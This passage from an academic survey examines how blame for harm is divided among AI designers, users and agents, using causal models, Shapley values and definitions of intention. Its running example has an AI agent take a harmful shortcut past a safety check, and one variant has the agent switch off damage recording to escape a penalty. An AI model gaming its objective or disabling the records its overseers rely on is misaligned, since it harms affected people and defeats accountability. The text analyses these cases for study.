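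*Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) describes two legal models for attributing responsibility. The first is based on intention and culpability, and requires that the party chose freely and voluntarily and actually knew the relevant facts. The second is based on risk and negligence, and requires that the party caused the damage and should have understood and avoided reasonably foreseeable consequences. The first model would use the beliefs the party actually had, and the second would use the beliefs it should have had.

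An AI agent's blame score can depend heavily on whether it is calculated from the agent's own beliefs or from those of a well-informed agent. An agent trained only for speed may never have learned to predict harm, because harm has no effect on its reward. If it sees no difference in risk between the two routes, its score is 0 by its own beliefs but 0.8, before accounting for costs, by the standard of a well-informed agent.

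The stricter standard is also harder to justify for an AI agent than for a person. The doctor is to blame for not knowing about the drug because he could have read the leaflet. An AI agent's ignorance may come entirely from its training, which the designer chose. Judging the agent by the beliefs it should have had could then mean blaming it for the designer's omission. The stricter standard is more convincing for a system that could easily have looked up the missing fact and didn't.

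### Epistemic standards for AI systems

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, argue for judging AI systems by what they should know. They study arrangements where an AI system makes the decisions it is confident about and *flags* the rest for a human to decide. To score how blameworthy the arrangement is as a whole, they compare its errors with those of a human working alone, and lower the score if the arrangement saves effort.

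For a particular error, Qi and colleagues ask whether the human working alone would have made it too. If not, the error was *avoidable*, and the AI system and whoever designed the flagging mechanism are both responsible. If the human would also have been wrong, the error was *inevitable*. The human is then responsible if the AI system flagged the case. If it didn't, the AI system and the designer are responsible, even though flagging wouldn't have helped. Qi and colleagues justify this by arguing that an AI system should always consider whether asking a human might reduce the risk of error.

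Qi and colleagues tested this on 5,863 chest X-rays, using a simple neural network as the AI system and a stronger network, ResNet-18, in place of the doctor. The task was to detect pneumonia. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The score fell from 0.896 for ResNet-18 alone to 0.831 for the combined system. They treat this drop as a sign of how blameworthy it was to introduce the AI system. They sorted the errors as follows.

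| Would the stand-in doctor have been wrong too? | Did the AI system flag the case? | Errors | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 2 | Doctor |
| Yes | No | 83 | AI system and designer of the flagging mechanism |
| No | No | 73 | AI system and designer of the flagging mechanism |

More than half of the errors are in the middle row, where flagging would have made no difference. There is still a case for assigning responsibility for them, because asking for help had a fair chance of working and the AI system couldn't have known in which cases it would fail. The stand-in would have avoided 73 of the 156 errors that the AI system didn't flag. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's score also depends on the risk beforehand, so it would assign some blame for these errors too.

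The rule has two more serious problems. It assigns responsibility jointly to the AI system and the designer without dividing it between them, and many disputes are about that division. It also rewards designers for flagging too many cases. If the mechanism passed every case to the doctor, the doctor would be responsible for all the remaining errors, even with hundreds of cases to review in a day.

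In a second study, Qi and colleagues replaced one of two human graders of school essays with GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. They measured how well the new marks agreed with the original ones on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement was 0.478, so they calculated a degree of blameworthiness of 1 − 0.478 = 0.522. The original marks came from the two human graders, with an expert stepping in when they disagreed widely. This method treats the humans' marks as correct and counts every disagreement against the new system, so the blameworthiness figure measures disagreement with the human graders and is only weak evidence of blame.

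### Knowing how to prevent the harm

Another approach makes knowledge a condition of blame instead of a factor in a score. Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, start with a simple test. A group of one or more players is to blame for an outcome if it occurred and they had a strategy that would have prevented it. Their example is a real case in which a four-year-old got hold of a gun and accidentally killed his cousin. The adult who had the gun never meant anyone to be hurt, but could have prevented the death by locking the gun away.

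In *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (2018), the same researchers found this test too harsh when players lack information. They imagine a self-driving truck whose brakes fail as it approaches a junction. The driver of a car can avoid a collision either by speeding up or by slowing down, depending on the truck's speed, but can't tell what that speed is and picks the wrong option. One strategy would have prevented the crash, but the driver had no way of knowing which. In a second version, the car drives itself and receives a radio signal with the truck's exact speed, so it is to blame if it makes the same choice.

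Naumov and Tao therefore require that the group knew how to prevent the outcome. Formally, there must be an action that would have prevented it in every situation the group couldn't distinguish from the real one. The self-driving car knows the speed, so it knows which of its two options would work. The human driver can't tell which of the two speeds is the real one, and neither option works at both. An AI system can thus be to blame where a human who did the same thing would not be, because the AI system had better information.

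In the deployment example, the AI agent meets this condition if it knows that the careful route never leads to harm. The user doesn't meet it, because keeping the check would have left a risk of 0.2. Like the strategic test of responsibility, the condition has the weakness of excluding anyone who could only have reduced the risk. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's score handles partial knowledge better. A driver who was 70% sure that speeding up would avoid the truck, but slowed down anyway, raised the probability of a crash from 0.3 to 0.7 by their own estimate. The driver's score is the difference, 0.4, if the two options were equally burdensome.

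The condition can also be too easy to meet. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) mentions a hotel guest who turns on a light and causes a short circuit, and who is clearly not responsible because they couldn't have known. But the guest did know how to prevent it, in Naumov and Tao's sense, because leaving the switch alone would have worked in every situation the guest considered possible. The guest just had no reason to expect a short circuit. The score handles this case correctly, since the guest would have thought that turning on the light added almost no risk.

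### Responsibility when the harm would have happened anyway

Beckers offers a rival definition, under which a party is responsible for an outcome if it meets three conditions. The *control condition* is that the party controlled its action. For current AI systems, he treats any action that results from the program working correctly as under the system's control, though philosophers argue a great deal about this condition. The *causal condition* is that the action caused the outcome. The *epistemic condition* is that the party believed it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently, which he defines precisely using probabilities.

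For the causal condition, Beckers uses his own definition of causation. Roughly, an action caused an outcome if it was a necessary part of a set of facts that guaranteed the outcome, either directly or through a chain of such steps. There must also have been an alternative action that would not have led to the outcome through the same chain or part of it.

Beckers prefers his definition to the modified Halpern-Pearl definition because of cases like this one. One man loads a second man's gun, but the second man doesn't shoot. A third man then shoots the prisoner, as he had planned to do if the second didn't. Under the Halpern-Pearl definition, loading the unused gun is part of a cause of the death, because the prisoner would have survived if the first man had left the gun empty and the second had tried to fire it. Beckers thinks this is wrong, and his definition avoids it because nobody fired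 the gun the first man loaded.

A party meets the epistemic condition if, by its own beliefs, at least one of these was true of some alternative:

1. The alternative would have made the outcome less likely.
2. The alternative would have left the outcome equally likely but made the party less likely to cause it.

The first clause uses Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's comparison but leaves out the costs. The second adapts the view of the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees that people should minimise the probability of causing the outcome themselves.

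Beckers puts the first clause ahead of the second because of a case in which a bomb explodes if either of two switches is on. The second of two assassins thinks there is a 60% chance that the first will turn on his switch, and turns on his own to make sure. This raises the probability of an explosion from 60% to 100%. But the bomb is wired so that leaving the second switch off would also count as a cause of the explosion whenever the first is on. The second assassin therefore has a 40% chance of causing the explosion if he acts and a 60% chance if he doesn't, so Braham and van Hees's rule absurdly implies that he did the right thing.

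Beckers disagrees with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner about the second clause. He imagines a firing squad of ten highly trained marksmen, each certain that the others will shoot and that the prisoner will die whatever he does. Nobody's shot raises the probability of death, so on their definition every marksman has a degree of blameworthiness of 0. Beckers considers it unacceptable that nobody is responsible. On Beckers's definition, a marksman whose bullet kills the prisoner is responsible, because he could have avoided causing the death without making it any more likely.

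Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this result in a similar case. Jones votes for Smith in an election, and the army will install Smith if he loses. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think it reasonable that Jones has no blame for Smith's victory if the army is certain to succeed. But people are rarely entitled to such certainty, and any doubt about the army gives Jones some blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also don't claim that blameworthiness is all there is to moral responsibility. Beckers regards responsibility as weaker than blame, which would also have to take costs into account. So the two sides disagree less than the firing squad example suggests, because they are partly measuring different things.

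The disagreement still matters for AI systems. In the overdetermined variant of the deployment example, the AI agent takes a harmful shortcut if the objective is speed-only or the user says to skip the check. Suppose the designer knows the user will skip the check, and the user knows the objective is speed-only. Each can then say that the harm would have happened anyway, so both score 0 for every value of S. The AI agent, which could have prevented the harm, takes all the blame. A little doubt raises these scores only slightly. With S = 10, a designer who thought there was a 30% chance that the user would keep the check would score 0.3 × 7/10 = 0.21. Beckers's definition makes both the designer and the user responsible, which seems closer to the truth.

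Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility, which compares the party's action with the safest alternative and ignores costs. It is the increase in the probability of the outcome plus α times the increase in the probability of the party causing it, where α sets the weight of the second increase. In the original deployment example, if the check only ever catches faults, the two increases are equal for each party. The degrees for the designer, user and AI agent are then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8, each multiplied by 1 + α, so the ranking is the same as when Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's score ignores cost.

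In the overdetermined variant, where the designer and the user each know what the other will do, the first part is 0 for both, so each has a degree of exactly α. Beckers doesn't say how large α should be, so the analyst has to choose it. His definition establishes that both are responsible, but how responsible they are depends entirely on that choice, much as the original ranking depends on S.

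## Dividing blame when the parties could have coordinated

In the overdetermined variant, the designer and the user each escape blame because the other would have produced the harm anyway. The same can happen in larger groups. Friedenberg and Halpern imagine 100 fishermen who live by a lake. If at least 10 of them overfish this year, all the fish will die out. Each fisherman thinks it very likely that at least 10 others will overfish, so they all do, and the fish die. No single choice made this noticeably more likely, so each fisherman's degree of blameworthiness is close to 0. Judging them by the beliefs they should have had doesn't make them more blameworthy, because their beliefs were correct. Yet the fish would have survived if 91 fishermen had held back.

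### Group blameworthiness

Friedenberg and Halpern therefore give groups a score too. *Group blameworthiness* compares what happened with what the group could have brought about by coordinating. The formula is the same as for one player, but each alternative is a new set of probabilities for what everyone does. For instance, if the fishermen installed sensors to monitor catches, each might have only a small chance of overfishing. The cost of an alternative includes the effort of arranging it as well as the cost of the actions themselves. As before, the group's score is the highest score among the alternatives.

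If no two fishermen speak the same language, coordinating is so hard that the group's blame score is close to 0. If they could easily have imposed an effective fine, the score is close to 1, whether or not they wanted to impose it. A larger group never scores lower than a smaller group within it, because the extra members can keep acting as they did.

The analyst assigns a cost directly to the result instead of modeling the lobbying or the sensors in detail. This keeps the model small, but the analyst then has to get the difficulty of coordinating from outside the model, and that difficulty largely determines the score.

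### Shares of the group's blame

To divide the group's score among its members, Friedenberg and Halpern propose three axioms:

- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to the score of the whole group.
- *Symmetry*: renaming the players changes nothing, so players who add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- *Strong monotonicity*: if a player adds at least as much to every group's score in one situation as in another, the player's share is at least as large in the first.

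A theorem that Young published in 1985 implies that only the Shapley value satisfies all three. Write B(G) for the score of group G and |G| for its size. With n players in total, player i's share is the sum, over all groups G that include i, of

(|G| − 1)! × (n − |G|)! / n! × [B(G) − B(G without i)]

The fraction is the probability that, when players join in random order, the players who join before i are exactly the other members of G. With three players, it is 1/3 when G is i alone, 1/6 for each pair that includes i, and 1/3 when G is all three.

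Friedenberg and Halpern's main example is a committee of seven voting on a bill that needs four votes. Everyone thinks it would be better for the bill to pass, but five vote no. One of the five believes each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes. She thinks any n members could have raised everyone's chance by 5n percentage points through social pressure, at a cost of 100 per member. Changing her own vote would have cost another 2,000.

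The published figures correspond to S = 5,000. If all seven had applied pressure, the bill's chance of passing would have risen by 0.453 at a cost of 700, so the group's score is 0.453 × 4,300/5,000 = 0.390. The first member's share is 0.073. The other rows of the table change one thing at a time.

| Change from the first member's case | Group's score | Member's share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.390 | 0.073 |
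| Changing her vote costs 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Pressure adds only 3n points | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| Pressure costs 150 per member | 0.361 | 0.068 |
| The others had a 40% chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| She voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

Making it easier for her to change her vote doesn't affect the group's score, because the best plan for all seven is to apply pressure and let her vote no. But it raises her share, because small groups can apply little pressure and do better if she changes her vote. When pressure is less effective, the group could have achieved less, but her share rises because her own vote matters more.

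Each row uses a different member's beliefs and costs, so the shares in the last column are not parts of one total. A designer and a user with different expectations would calculate different divisions of blame. Settling a dispute requires one agreed set of beliefs, such as those of a reasonable person.

### Shares in the deployment example

Leaving out costs, a group's score in the deployment example is the most it could have lowered the 0.8 probability of harm.

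| Group | AI agent adapts to the objective | AI agent's policy stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | 0.8 | 0 |
| User | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| AI agent | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Designer and user | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Designer and AI agent | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| User and AI agent | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| All three | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If the AI agent adapts, the designer adds 0.8 alone, 0.2 when joining the user, and nothing when joining a group that includes the AI agent. The designer's share is therefore 1/3 × 0.8 + 1/6 × 0.2 = 0.3. The AI agent's share is also 0.3, and the user's is 0.2. If the AI agent's policy stays fixed, the shares are 0 for the designer, 0.3 for the user and 0.5 for the AI agent. In both cases, the shares add up to 0.8.

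Holding the policy fixed changed only the designer's individual score, but when blame is divided into shares, the blame the designer no longer bears goes to the others, with 0.1 going to the user and 0.2 to the AI agent. Choosing the wrong column would therefore assign too little blame to the designer and too much to the user.

Costs can greatly change how blame is divided. Suppose S = 10, coordination is free, and lost reward doesn't count as a cost to the AI agent. The designer alone scores 0.56, the user alone 0.54, the two together 0.56, and any group with the AI agent 0.8. The shares are 0.19 for the designer, 0.18 for the user and 0.43 for the AI agent, which could have prevented the harm at no cost.

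In the overdetermined variant, the designer and the user each score 0 alone but 1 together if we ignore costs. Any group that includes the AI agent also scores 1. The designer and the user therefore get shares of 1/6 each and the AI agent gets 2/3, as in Baier and colleagues' causal version. This means the designer and the user can no longer escape blame by blaming each other.

How much blame the designer and user get depends on how easily they could have coordinated. With S = 10 and costs of 3 for the guarded objective, 1 for keeping the check and 2 for reaching an agreement, the pair's score drops to 0.4 and each one's share to about 0.07. If they had no way of coordinating, the AI agent would again take all the blame.

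### Does a group's blame always divide?

Cooper argues in *Collective Responsibility* (1968) that a group can be to blame even when none of its members is. He describes a tennis club that has to close because it lacks team spirit, although the committee tried hard, the members paid promptly and everyone made an effort to be friendly. Each member did all that anyone could expect, so he thinks we can blame only the club. An old stamp collection consists of old stamps, but a delicious stew need not contain any delicious ingredients, and he thinks blame can work like the stew. Friedenberg and Halpern acknowledge that Cooper would probably reject efficiency, the requirement that the members' blame add up to the group's, in such cases.

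Cooper's argument is also an objection to the group score itself. He denies that a group must have been able to avoid an outcome to be blamed for it, and thinks it is enough that most clubs in similar circumstances would have survived. But this seems closer to judging the club's quality than to blaming it. If a designer, a user and an AI agent could not have prevented a harm without unreasonable sacrifice, there is little blame to divide, though their inability to prevent it may be a good reason to withdraw the system.

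Ludwig (2019), in *From Individual to Collective Responsibility*, objects that blaming only the group gives nobody a reason to behave differently. He holds that a group's responsibility must consist entirely of its members' responsibility, but he doesn't think the members' shares have to add up to the total. Suppose ten men beat someone to death with equal blows. If we divided the blame, each would be responsible for a tenth of a death, and they could reduce their shares by recruiting more attackers. Ludwig concludes that each is as responsible as if he had acted alone, even if nine attackers would have been enough.

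He extends this to harms that people foresee but don't intend, unless the total is a sum of separate harms. For example, if twenty bystanders each take $1,000 from an overturned armoured car without acting together, each is responsible only for the $1,000 they took.

This is a serious problem for the Shapley value. Friedenberg and Halpern were dissatisfied with individual scores close to 0, but if the 100 fishermen are all alike, the Shapley value divides the group's score equally among them. That score can't exceed 1, so no fisherman's share can be larger than 0.01. On Ludwig's view, every fisherman who foresaw the loss is fully to blame.

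The best reply is that a share of 0.01 may be a sensible guide to how much of the loss one fisherman should pay for, but a poor guide to how badly he behaved. The law often separates the two questions in a similar way. A wrongdoer who has had to pay the victim the whole sum may then seek contributions from the others, and Friedenberg and Halpern expect blameworthiness to matter mainly at that stage.

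### Roles and duties

The designer and the AI agent get equal shares of 0.3 by symmetry, because each adds as much as the other to every group. But the designer has a duty of care and chose the reward that made the AI agent take the shortcut. Friedenberg and Halpern note that courts may consider how far someone departed from a legal norm, a factor their definition omits.

Costs and the choice of whose beliefs to use can capture some differences between roles. To capture the rest, one can give up symmetry and assign the players weights. *How to share joint liability* (Dehez and Ferey, 2013) uses weighted Shapley values to divide damages according to both causation and degree of misconduct. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* defends the approach from a legal perspective.

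*On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (Dehez, 2015) gives the formula for wrongdoers who act one after another. Suppose the first causes damage of 60 and thereby makes it possible for the second to cause another 40. With equal weights, they split the 40 equally, so the first pays 80 and the second pays 20. If the second wrongdoer's misconduct has three times the weight of the first's, the first pays 70 and the second pays 30.

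In the deployment example, the same method has the opposite effect. Giving the designer a weight of 2 and the others 1 each lowers the designer's share from 0.3 to 0.17. A player with a heavier weight is likely to join the group later. Joining late increases a player's contribution when the players depend on one another, as the two wrongdoers do, but reduces it when one player could have done another's job, as here.

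Dehez warns that a larger weight can lower a player's share, and mentions another version in which a larger weight makes the player likely to join earlier. With the same weights, this version gives 0.43 to the designer, 0.15 to the user and 0.22 to the AI agent. An analyst who wants the shares to reflect a duty of care therefore has to choose the version as carefully as the weights.

### Blame for a series of decisions

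Friedenberg and Halpern allow each player only one action. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, study players who act repeatedly and share a common reward. The loss they divide is the difference between the best total reward the team could expect and what its actual policies earn on average. They compare five rules:

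- *Marginal contribution* blames each player for what it could have improved alone.
- The Shapley value.
- The *Banzhaf index* averages a player's contributions over all groups, with equal weight for each group, instead of over joining orders.
- *Max-efficient rationality* assigns as much blame as possible without giving any group more than it could have improved.
- *Average participation*, their own proposal, splits what each group could have improved equally among its members, leaving out any who never make a difference, and averages the results over all groups.

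The last column below shows each rule applied to the deployment example, with an AI agent that adapts and the probability of harm as the loss.

| Rule | Can total blame exceed the loss? | Does it always equal the loss? | Can a player get more blame for doing better? | Designer, user, AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | Yes | No | No | 0.8, 0.6, 0.8 |
| Shapley value | No | Yes | Yes | 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 |
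| Banzhaf index | Yes | No | Yes | 0.25, 0.15, 0.25 |
| Max-efficient rationality | No | No | No guarantee | Any split of 0.8 with at most 0.6 for the user |
| Average participation | No | No | Not if the same players can make a difference | 0.27, 0.24, 0.27 |

The fourth column shows a weakness of the Shapley value that is not obvious from its axioms. In an invented example, a user supervises an AI agent and can be relaxed or vigilant. The table gives the team's reward.

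| | Careless AI agent | Careful AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed user | 0 | 10 |
| Vigilant user | 2 | 4 |

Because the AI agent is in fact careless, the user's vigilance raises the team's reward from 0 to 2, but it also raises the user's Shapley share of the blame from 1 to 3. A relaxed user could have added 2 by becoming vigilant alone and nothing if the AI agent had already become careful, which averages 1. A vigilant user could have added nothing by changing alone but 6 by relaxing if the AI agent had already become careful, which averages 3. The rule penalises the user for adapting to the AI agent's real faults. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule can avoid this problem while also satisfying efficiency and symmetry and giving no blame to players who never make a difference.

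The problem appeared in a simulation where one player moved a figure around a grid and a second player could override those moves but incurred a penalty for doing so. The second player used a model of the first to decide when to intervene. The second player helped the team most when this model was correct, but the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index assigned it the least blame when the model was wrong. Marginal contribution and average participation assigned it the least blame when the model was correct.

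A second simulation resembled the fishermen's problem. Four players each chose between two actions, and the team earned a reward only if enough of them chose the second. All of them chose the first. When one player switching would have earned the reward, marginal contribution assigned more blame in total than the whole loss. It assigned none when two players had to switch, because nobody could have improved the result alone. The Shapley value always divided exactly the whole loss among the players.

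In legal economics, *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (2021) reaches a more favourable conclusion, finding that the Shapley value gives people who simultaneously cause harm optimal incentives to take care. But that result is about legal damages, so it doesn't remove the problem for a supervisor whom we score against an ideal partner.

Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that an investigator's uncertainty about the players' policies should never increase anyone's blame. Using a single best estimate of the policies often violates this requirement. Giving each player the lowest blame that fits the evidence satisfies it, but leaves more of the loss unassigned as uncertainty grows. The researchers conclude that no rule is best for every purpose. All five rules divide an average loss, so they don't explain a particular incident. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution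 in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) addresses particular incidents.

### Teams of language-model agents

Developers face a practical version of this problem when several language-model agents work on a task together and fail. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures from 127 such systems in a benchmark called Who&When. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the AI agent responsible for each failure and its decisive error. An error is decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps, would have made the task succeed. If there are several, only the earliest counts. The experts were unsure about 15–30% of their initial labels. The best automated methods found the right AI agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

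Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, combine Shapley values with counterfactual simulations. They score each AI agent by multiplying its Shapley value by how much the result would improve if that agent performed normally, and blame the agent with the highest score. The next table compares this method with asking GPT-4o to judge the log. In each cell, the first figure is for automatically generated teams, and the second is for a hand-built team with longer logs.

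| Method | Right AI agent (%) | Right step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 / 12.0 | 19.1 / 4.2 |
| GPT-4o reads the whole log at once | 54.3 / 55.2 | 12.5 / 5.3 |
| GPT-4o reads one step at a time | 35.2 / 34.5 | 25.5 / 7.0 |
| Ma and colleagues | 48.5 / 56.8 | 36.2 / 18.2 |

The causal method is clearly better at finding the step but no better overall at finding the AI agent, and finding the agent matters more for dividing blame. Without Shapley values, its accuracy on the generated teams fell from 48.5% to 42.1% for AI agents and from 36.2% to 24.5% for steps. Ma and colleagues set aside only a tenth of the 184 failures for testing, so a difference of six points may come from a single case. GPT-4o is far behind current models, so these figures are a poor guide to what automated judges can do now.

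Their diagnoses still helped with repairs. In 50 failed runs, changes based on the diagnoses raised the success rate from 15.4% to 37.8%, compared with 18.3% for random changes.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) instead reruns a single AI agent many times from a chosen step and records how often it still fails. In a synthetic test where failure required two steps to go wrong together, the steps had Shapley values of 0.44 and 0.45, which sum to very nearly the correct total of 0.91. Testing one step at a time can't divide the blame for such a failure, because each step appears either fully responsible or irrelevant, depending on whether the other stays fixed. To name a single step, Shah picks the last one at which a new decision could still have rescued the run, whereas Zhang and colleagues pick the first decisive error. The two rules can therefore assign the same failure to different steps,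 and so to different AI agents.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failed run can have several plausible attributions, and that methods should find all of them instead of a single culprit. In a case from *DCFA* (2026), a first analysis blamed the coordinating AI agent for moving on without noticing that information was missing. A counterfactual check then shifted the blame to an assistant that later made up the missing information. Both could reasonably share the blame.

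Rerunning a team without one member may also leave a group that could not have done the task, and the Shapley formula ignores this. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an AI agent's contribution depends on the workflow, because others reuse and transform its messages.

Most of these methods divide blame only among the AI agents or their steps, and leave out the designer and the user. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026) goes somewhat further by separating the effect of a financial agent's decisions from the effect of infrastructure faults. It then uses the Shapley value to divide the effect of the faults among individual messages. Shah's software can also edit what the AI agent has read or replace the model partway through a run. An investigator could use these operations to test the effect of a user's instruction or a designer's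 choice of model, and so include both parties when dividing blame.

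## Telling a bad objective, misuse and the agent's own incentives apart

Suppose two users each tell the AI agent to skip the safety check, one to save time and the other because they want the harm to happen. Only the second is misusing the agent, but if lost enjoyment of the harm doesn't count as a cost, both users score 0.54 with S = 10. Shapley shares don't separate the two cases either, because they come from the same scores.

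Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that their degree of blameworthiness leaves out intention. In one of their examples, Jones poisons Smith's drink, certain that a man called Black would otherwise have persuaded him to shoot Smith. Jones's degree of blameworthiness for the death is then 0, even though he fully intended to kill Smith.

Identifying the kind of failure that occurred requires looking at why each party acted. Causal models help by showing which outcomes a party was trying to bring about and which variables its payoffs gave it a reason to influence.

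### Would the party still have preferred the act?

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) imagine that Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. By the rough test of intention given earlier, Bob intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test makes this exact, and Ward and colleagues restate it for policies, so that an analyst can apply it to one player in a game while the other players' policies stay fixed. The player intended to influence a set of variables Y if some alternative policy meets this condition:

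expected utility of the actual policy ≤ expected utility of the alternative, with Y held at the values it would have had under the actual policy

No smaller part of Y may meet the condition, which keeps out side effects such as Alice's car.

The test uses sets of variables because people often act for several reasons. Suppose Louis wants both Rufus and Sibella dead and plants a bomb that will kill them both. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and if Sibella were going to die anyway, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. Neither death therefore seems intended when considered alone. But if both were going to die anyway, he would have no reason to plant the bomb, so he intended both deaths.

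The analyst must also decide which alternatives to compare the action with. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both results. If the alternative is another job that pays the same but would please his parents instead, he intends only to impress his girlfriend, because he would have earned the money in either job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest comparing the action with a default, such as doing nothing, and with what society regards as the moral choice.

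A person can intend to influence a variable without intending the value it ends up with. A surgeon who operates on a cancer patient intends to influence whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient's death if the operation fails. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore count an outcome as intended only if it is the best for that person among the outcomes they thought possible.

### What Ward and colleagues change

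Ward and colleagues think this last step is wrong. Suppose a recommendation system earns reward when a user keeps watching. It can show addictive content, which keeps everybody watching, but it earns even more when a user falls asleep with the app running. Under the older definition, the system intends only for users to fall asleep, because that is the best possible outcome for it, even though it has no way of making them do so. Under the same definition, it doesn't intend the ordinary watching that it chose the addictive content to produce.

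Under this definition, the analyst fixes an outcome only in some *settings* (particular values of the noise variables) and looks for the smallest collection of settings that would make an alternative just as good. A player intentionally causes the outcome only in those settings. The recommender therefore intends users to watch in settings where its content affects whether they watch, and doesn't intend anything in settings where they have fallen asleep.

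Ward and colleagues prove that whenever a player intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the player's own model of the world. A player can therefore intentionally cause only what it believes it can affect. The player's model may be wrong, so it can intend a harm that its action could not in fact have produced.

Their definition covers only direct intent, where the party wants the outcome for its own sake or as a means to something else. Lawyers also recognise indirect intent, which includes side effects that are almost certain. Ward and colleagues give the example of a person who puts a bomb on a plane to collect insurance on the aircraft. The plan doesn't depend on the passengers dying, but the bomber would have a poor defence in calling their deaths unintended. Similarly, a designer who didn't intend a harm under this definition may still have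 known it would happen.

Analysts rarely have direct access to an AI system's beliefs or utilities, so Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural test. The analyst guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes its policy. If it does, this is evidence that the system intended the outcome. The behavioural test agrees with the definition based on beliefs and utilities if the system responds optimally to every change and departs from its alternative policy only to gain something.

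They tried this on GPT-4. When a user described a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin, which suggests it had intended the user to get help. Another result was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

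Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations. The model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the word may have led it to give more weight to avoiding harm. Either way, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the same difficulty arises with any system we test by telling it things.

### Response incentives and control incentives

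Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, start from the payoffs rather than from a particular act. One of the incentives they define is the *response incentive*. A player has a response incentive on a variable if, under every optimal policy, changing that variable would sometimes change the player's decision. This is desirable when an AI system responds to its shutdown button, but not when it responds to an applicant's race.

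One example of a bad incentive arises in a system that predicts students' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the grade, but gender does not affect the grade. An accurate predictor will therefore respond to race through the school, but has no incentive to respond to gender. Hiding the school from the system removes the incentive to respond to race.

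In the deployment example, an AI agent trained only for speed takes the shortcut whatever the user says, so it has no response incentive on the instruction. The user made the shortcut more dangerous but didn't persuade the AI agent to take it. Under a guarded objective with the smaller penalty of 10, the AI agent takes care when the user says "skip" and takes the shortcut when the user says "keep". The instruction now affects its route, so it has a response incentive.

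An *instrumental control incentive* concerns what a player has a reason to influence. The analyst finds it in three steps:

1. Work out the player's expected utility under an optimal policy.
2. Keep the player's action the same, but give the variable the value it would have had under a different action.
3. Recalculate the expected utility. If it changes, and some such change exists under every optimal policy, the player has a control incentive on the variable.

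A control incentive on harm isn't by itself a bad sign, because the definition covers incentives to push a variable in either direction. For example, a guarded AI agent takes the careful route and gets 6. If harm were as likely as after a shortcut with no check, it would expect 6 − 0.8 × 30 = −18, so it has a control incentive on harm. A speed-only agent gets 10 with or without harm, so it has no such incentive. The guarded agent is the safer of the two, because its incentive is to prevent harm.

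Everitt and colleagues prove that the diagram alone, without any numbers, is often enough to rule out a control incentive. A diagram allows a control incentive on a variable X exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision to X and on to the player's utility. Without such a path, either the decision can't change X or changing X can't change the utility. When the path exists, some choice of numbers will produce the incentive, but the actual numbers may not. Ward and colleagues prove that the same criterion holds for intention.

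All of these results cover one player making one decision. Ward and colleagues leave the case of several decisions for future work. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* uses its classification of interventions to evaluate and modify incentives in games with several players, but this result is not a criterion that one can check by looking at a path in the graph.

The deployment example shows why the extension isn't simple. Suppose the designer would lose 20 if harm occurred. The arrows from the objective lead only to the designer's and the AI agent's utilities. No path runs from the objective through harm to the designer's utility, so by the path criterion the designer has no incentive to control harm. But the designer can lower the risk by 0.8 through the AI agent's policy, a link that the ordinary diagram omits. For the user and the AI agent, one can avoid this problem by fixing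 everyone else's policy and treating the game as a single decision. This doesn't work for the designer, because the AI agent's policy has to adapt to the objective.

### Four variants of the deployment example

The next table compares four versions of the example. In each, the user tells the AI agent to skip the check. The designer has chosen a speed-only objective in the first two and a guarded objective in the last two.

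| Variant | Change | Probability of harm | Who intends the harm? | Does the AI agent have a control incentive on harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effect | None | 0.8 | Nobody | No |
| Malicious user | The user gains 5 if harm occurs | 0.8 | The user | No |
| Loophole | The objective penalises only recorded damage, and the AI agent can turn off recording at a cost of 1 | 0.8 | Nobody | No, but it has one on the record |
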